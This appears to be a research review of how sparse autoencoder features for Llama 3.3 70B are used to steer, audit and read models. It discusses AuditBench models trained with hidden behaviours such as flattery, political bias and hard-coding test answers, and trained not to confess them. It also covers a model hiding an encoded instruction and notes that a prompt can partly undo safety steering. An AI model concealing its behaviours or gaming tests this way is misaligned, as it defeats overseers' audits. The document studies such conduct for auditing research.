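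They then applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A judge model rated 44% of the answers truthful with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. Suppression scored higher in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare. Berg and colleagues take this as a sign that the features may track honesty in general. The judge model saw only the question and the answer, without a list of correct answers.

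Other controls varied the opening prompt. When the conversation began with a task on Roman history, a task on ideas about consciousness, or no task, the model never claimed to have experiences, whether the features were suppressed or amplified (20 trials per combination). Suppression therefore doesn't produce such claims without the prompt about focus.

Berg and colleagues also checked whether suppression simply weakened the model's safety training, using prompts for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content. They found no systematic effect, though average toxicity rose from 1.00 with suppression to 2.05 with amplification, on a scale from 1 to 5.

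Berg and colleagues do not report two important controls. The first is how often the unsteered model claims to be conscious after the prompt about focus. If it does so 90% of the time, amplification caused nearly all of the difference between the steered conditions, and if the figure is 20%, suppression did. The second is a test with random features steered at similar strength, which would show whether the features' labels had anything to do with the result.

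General damage from steering could explain part of the TruthfulQA result. Auto Steer lowered the same model's accuracy on exam questions, and Berg and colleagues set several features at once to values close to the one at which the pirate feature alone transformed the model's style. The scores under suppression (44%) and amplification (20%) could both be lower than the unsteered model's score. If so, suppression did not make the model more truthful, and amplification lowered the score further.

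Damage is a less convincing explanation for the answers about consciousness, because the published examples are mostly fluent. But the subject of the features may have influenced the answers. When the features were amplified, the model called itself a machine built to maintain an "illusion of awareness" and described its words as a fabrication. A feature about deception might well encourage such phrases, much as the pirate feature led the model to measure a galaxy in knots. The judge model would count these phrases as denials of consciousness whether or not the feature affects the model's honesty.

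One label, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", appears in both studies, probably for the same feature, since both groups used Goodfire's dictionary for the same model. When Berg and colleagues suppressed it, the model nearly always said it was conscious. When DeLeeuw and colleagues set it to either −1 or +1, the model still lied about being a snail.

These results are compatible, because a feature can affect one kind of answer and not another. But they make it harder to treat the feature as a general switch for honesty, which should have affected the lie in the game too. However, the game result for this feature rests on one screenshot per setting, and the prompt had ordered the model to win. A lie told to follow the rules of a game may also work differently inside the model from a false statement the model makes about itself. Comparing the effects properly would require running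 both tasks with the same feature and strengths, with enough trials, and testing random features alongside it.

### When the model recovers from steering

The model sometimes corrects itself while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked it how-to questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, while adding the direction of an unrelated feature at every token. They set the strength for each feature so that the model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 on average. The judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the attempts and counted a new one only when the steered model explicitly started again.

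In one case, the model was explaining how to calculate a probability with a feature for body positions raised. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a proper explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, although the second still contained a stray reference to the physics of light.

Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials, and in 3.8% its last attempt was better than its first. Four smaller models improved in this way in fewer than 1% of trials. No model started again in the 7,892 trials without steering.

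McKenzie and colleagues then looked for features involved in the restarts by using Ember to compare answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. They found 26. Setting all 26 to zero cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features that were active about as often and as strongly did not reduce either rate. This control, which the consciousness experiment lacked, gives good evidence that these particular features contribute to the restarts. Most restarts remained, though, so the features are only part of the cause.

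The effect is less certain on new questions. McKenzie and colleagues chose the features using the same 38 questions on which they measured the effect, so they tested 20 others. They report that successful corrections fell by 30–45%, but their results table shows that zeroing all 26 features lowered the rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a 24% reduction. With about 240 trials in each condition, that is a difference of roughly three answers.

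Goodfire trained the SAE on layer 50, but McKenzie and colleagues added its directions at layer 33 because this gave clearer results. A direction learned at one layer may not mean the same thing 17 layers earlier, and choosing a layer for its results can exaggerate an effect. They partly addressed this by steering with directions taken from Wikipedia topics at layer 33. The model corrected itself successfully in 3.6% of 278 trials, so the recovery doesn't depend on the SAE's directions.

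The model can start again without detecting the steering, because reading its own off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the off-topic beginnings of steered answers and let it continue. It started again in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model on the same questions. Its corrections also succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering, so steering makes correction harder.

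Why the model stays on topic afterwards is harder to explain. Under continued steering, answers averaged 8.7 without a preceding on-topic passage and 30.4 with one as long as the model's correction. The model's own corrected text scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. But they took the corrected texts from episodes where the correction had succeeded, which favors those texts in the comparison.

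Goodfire saw a related effect in DeepSeek R1, where pushing some features too far made the model return to its original behaviour before it became incoherent. Goodfire had not seen this in models without reasoning training and suspected that the training caused it. Llama 3.3 70B had no reasoning training, so its restarts suggest that at least some recovery is possible without it. The restart study is not fully independent of Goodfire, because Murat Cubuktepe co-wrote both it and the December 2024 post. It also shares two authors, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, with the consciousness study.

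One sentence in the prompt affected recovery more than the 26 features did. When McKenzie and colleagues told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. A user's prompt could therefore partly undo steering meant to make a model safer. Without such a prompt, explicit recovery is too rare to explain why the model kept lying in the snail game. The judge model did not count silent recoveries, so their frequency is unknown.

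## Outside tests that use the features to read the model

To read a model with an SAE, a researcher runs the model on a text without changing its activations and looks at which features are active. This is a different test from steering. A feature might be active whenever a text mentions fraud, and so be useful for detecting it, even if raising or lowering the feature hardly changes the model's replies because nothing in the later layers depends on it. A feature can also be useful for steering but poor at detection. Goodfire's pirate feature changed how the model spoke, but this doesn't show that it is active on all pirate speech, or only on pirate speech.

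Reading also depends more on labels than steering does, because someone who steers can check a label against the model's replies, while someone who reads a list of active features usually has only the labels.

### Looking for hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play PRISM-4, a fictional AI model, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most replies, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one copy gives only positive feedback to users who work at the AI company Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

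The researchers taught each behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which gives a model good answers to imitate, or KTO, which also penalises confessions. Applying these four training recipes to 14 behaviours produced 56 models. The team also built versions on the smaller Qwen 3 14B, but the main results come from Llama.

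An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions each model without being told its behaviour, then makes ten guesses at what the behaviour is. A run succeeds if a judge model marks any of the ten as correct. The agent can always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also has one extra tool. Each tool gets 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models.

For the SAE tool, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model on 50 general prompts, took the activations at layer 50 and kept the 50 most active features on each token. This is far too much for an agent to read, so Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed features for syntax and other low-level patterns. It then scored how well the remaining features on each token fitted a common theme, and the researchers discarded tokens that scored below 0.4. Both filters rely on Goodfire's labels, so they could remove a useful feature with a wrong label before the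 agent saw it. The agent also can't choose the prompts, so it can't, for example, check which features become active when the model talks to someone from Anthropic.

With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second language model to write many text fragments, which the target model continues outside the chat format. Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs gave "little benefit" on any type of target. They plot the SAE tool's overall success rate but give no number for it in the text.

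The text gives averages for the five tools that use the model's internals, including the SAE tool. On models trained with documents and SFT, these tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained with conversations and SFT, and they lowered success by about 3.5 points on the KTO models. These figures are corrected, because a bug in the original KTO data taught some models to write the user's next message. The team retrained those models and repeated the experiments. The team's March 2026 summary of *AuditBench* gives the older figure of about 37% for chat alone.

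In the forum discussion of *AuditBench*, one commenter was surprised that KTO training hurt the performance of tools that look inside the model as much as that of text-based tools, since the training had targeted confessions in text. The commenter took this as evidence against this kind of interpretability for auditing. Another agreed about current methods but thought much better ones might exist.

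SAEs did help with a model that the researchers had trained, using documents and SFT, to criticise AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The active features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments, so the agent asked about AI policy until the model's bias became clear. Other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles, language models trained to describe activations in words, led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and two text-based tools in 15.

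This model was also one of the 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools and set the 0.4 threshold for the SAE filter. The improvement from 1 to 8 may therefore be larger than the tool would achieve on a new model.

With another model, the agent had a relevant feature and failed to use it. When this model is given an impossible programming task, it writes code that returns the answers the tests expect and presents this as a full solution. The SAE tool returned a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and never looked for the cheating. The label accurately named the subject but not what the model does wrong. The subject alone helped more in the regulation case, because a model's opinion of a policy is an obvious thing to ask about.

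The SAE was also at a disadvantage because Goodfire trained it on the original Llama 3.3 70B, and Sheshadri and colleagues applied it unchanged to models with altered weights. For their steering tool, they computed new vectors for each model because the same prompts produce different activations once the weights change. That shift could also make SAE features less accurate, and the SAE can't have learned features for anything that only the later training introduced. The regulation case shows that some features still worked. Comparing the SAE's reconstruction error on the original and altered models would show how much accuracy it lost.

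*AuditBench* tests a whole procedure that combines one SAE, Goodfire's labels, two filters, fixed prompts and one agent. It is good evidence that this procedure adds little to chatting with the model, but it doesn't show which part is responsible. The researchers expect that more capable agents may need less help to use such tools.

### Reading collections of text

The features can also describe texts that Llama did not write. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran documents through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest value that each of Goodfire's features reached on any token:

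$$v_k = \max_t\, h_k(t)$$

Here $h_k(t)$ is the value of feature $k$ on token $t$. Each document becomes a list of 65,536 numbers, most of them labeled. A dense embedding, the usual way to turn a text into numbers, is much shorter, but its individual numbers have no readable meaning.

The researchers compared two collections of documents by looking for features that appear in many more documents of one than of the other. They first tried this on texts with known differences in film genre or tone. GPT-5 scored the labels of the top five features, giving 1 for a match with the true difference, 0.5 for a related label and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone. In one failure, the method found a feature about groups gathering to share stories when the texts had been rewritten in an imaginative tone.

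They then compared answers from Grok-4 with answers from nine other models and found differences such as Grok-4 clarifying ambiguous questions more often. Their baselines used a language model to read the answers and list differences. The SAE method found differences with larger gaps in frequency than the baselines did, and the baselines cost two to eight times as much.

Jiang and colleagues also used the features to find concepts that unexpectedly appear together. They hid ten documents with planted patterns, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 others. The SAE method recovered the patterns, while a language model's success depended on the order of the documents. In the training data for a model called Tulu 3, the method linked maths questions to answers about hope, because the answers included the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tests on new questions confirmed that Tulu 3 had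 learned to add the phrase to its answers, even for some coding problems.

Labels also let a user choose what to group texts by. To group 1,000 solutions to school maths problems, Jiang and colleagues used only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". The groups differed in how the solutions were written, for example with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since". Dense embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or time. But the SAE groups were less distinct. Given only descriptions of the groups, a language model put 55–75% of the texts in the right SAE group, compared with 42–98% for the dense embeddings.

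In searches for properties such as tone or style, the SAE method matched or beat the baselines on most of the six collections, and did best on text produced by or for chatbots. When the researchers searched for examples of a model stuck in a loop, a dense embedding returned a text about loops, while the SAE method returned a text that repeated itself. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

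These results are stronger than those from *AuditBench*, but the task is easier. The property is present in the text, and the method can compare thousands of documents, so errors on single documents matter less. The results don't show that Llama uses any of these features when it writes a reply.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested the comparison method again, with the same SAE and a better language-model baseline. They pointed out that a gap in frequency combines two things. If $f$ is the share of answer pairs in which a behaviour appears and $a$ is how often it points to the right model when it does, the gap is

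$$f\,(2a - 1)$$

A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears in every pair and points to the right model 55% of the time. Kempf and colleagues therefore measured $f$ and $a$ separately on 500 new prompts.

Across three pairs of models, the two methods did about equally well on both measures, but the language model described differences in more general terms. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported that one used tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols used to draw tables. For a Qwen model trained on bad financial advice, only the language model detected that the answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. A feature that activates on particular tokens may easily miss a property of the whole answer. Neither method detected that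 a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption rarely showed in its answers. The SAE's advantage in the earlier study therefore seems to depend partly on the baseline and the score. Neel Nanda co-wrote both studies, so they are not fully independent.

### Bad labels and bad features

Jiang and colleagues found 61,521 descriptions for the 65,536 features, so about 4,000 features had none. They suggest this may be because Goodfire removed harmful features, but Goodfire removed only about 2,300 features from this SAE, which would leave about 1,700 unaccounted for.

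Researchers who used the existing labels did not fully trust them. For each comparison of models, Jiang and colleagues rewrote the labels of the 200 features that differed most, to reduce the effect of bad labels. They showed a language model ten texts that activate the feature and ten that don't, and asked what distinguished the two sets. They still warned the model summarising the results that "some features are not accurate". Kempf and colleagues also rewrote labels to improve their quality.

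Neuronpedia's labels also have problems. It labels feature 45033 "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", which combines a fashion brand, a German word for a set of teeth, electric bicycles and the French word for trees. The page lists the feature as active on 0.158% of tokens but shows no example texts and no score for the label, so a visitor can't check it. Feature 978 has no label and no known activations. Neuronpedia built these pages from 10,000 chat prompts of 128 tokens each, so the feature may be dead, or it may respond to something missing from this sample. Two pages aren't enough to show how common such cases are.

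A feature with a wrong label may still be active on a consistent set of texts, and then a new label fixes the problem. Relabeling doesn't help if the feature is bad, meaning that it is active on an unrelated mixture of texts or misses many cases of its supposed concept. The absorption that Goodfire suspected on its map would be a fault in the feature itself, and Jiang and colleagues list absorption among the limits of their method.

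When Jiang and colleagues rewrote every label using chats and a general text collection, search improved on text similar to those sources. The features had not changed, so at least some of the earlier errors came from the labels. The improvement also means a label can fit the kind of text it was based on but fit other kinds poorly.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to answer in Polish, without revealing it. A smaller model, which could not decode the instruction, saw the conversation and made five guesses at what the instruction was. In one condition it also received the Goodfire labels of the most informative features, and in another it received the tokens whose vectors lie closest to those same features. GPT-4 scored the best guess for similarity to the real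 instruction.

| Extra information | Score on ordinary questions | Score on direct questions about the secret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 13.4 |
| Labels of the features | 19.9 | 26.3 |
| Tokens closest to the same features | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| Tokens closest to the activation itself | 48.8 | 52.2 |

On ordinary questions, the guesser did worse with the labels than with no extra information, but tokens from the same features helped, so the features contained useful information that the labels did not convey. Tokens closest to the raw activation helped most, so the SAE was unnecessary for this task. Cywiński and colleagues think that tokens work well for secrets that a single word can express, and that the value of descriptions depends heavily on their quality. On a Gemma model that secretly knew the user's gender, descriptions from a different SAE worked much better than tokens.

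Nobody has published an error rate for the labels of the whole 70B dictionary. To estimate one, a researcher could draw features at random, use each feature's label to predict which new texts will activate it, and repeat the test with a fresh label. The old label is bad if only the fresh one predicts well, and the feature itself is probably bad if neither does. Running *AuditBench* again with fresh labels would show whether the old ones made its SAE tool less effective.
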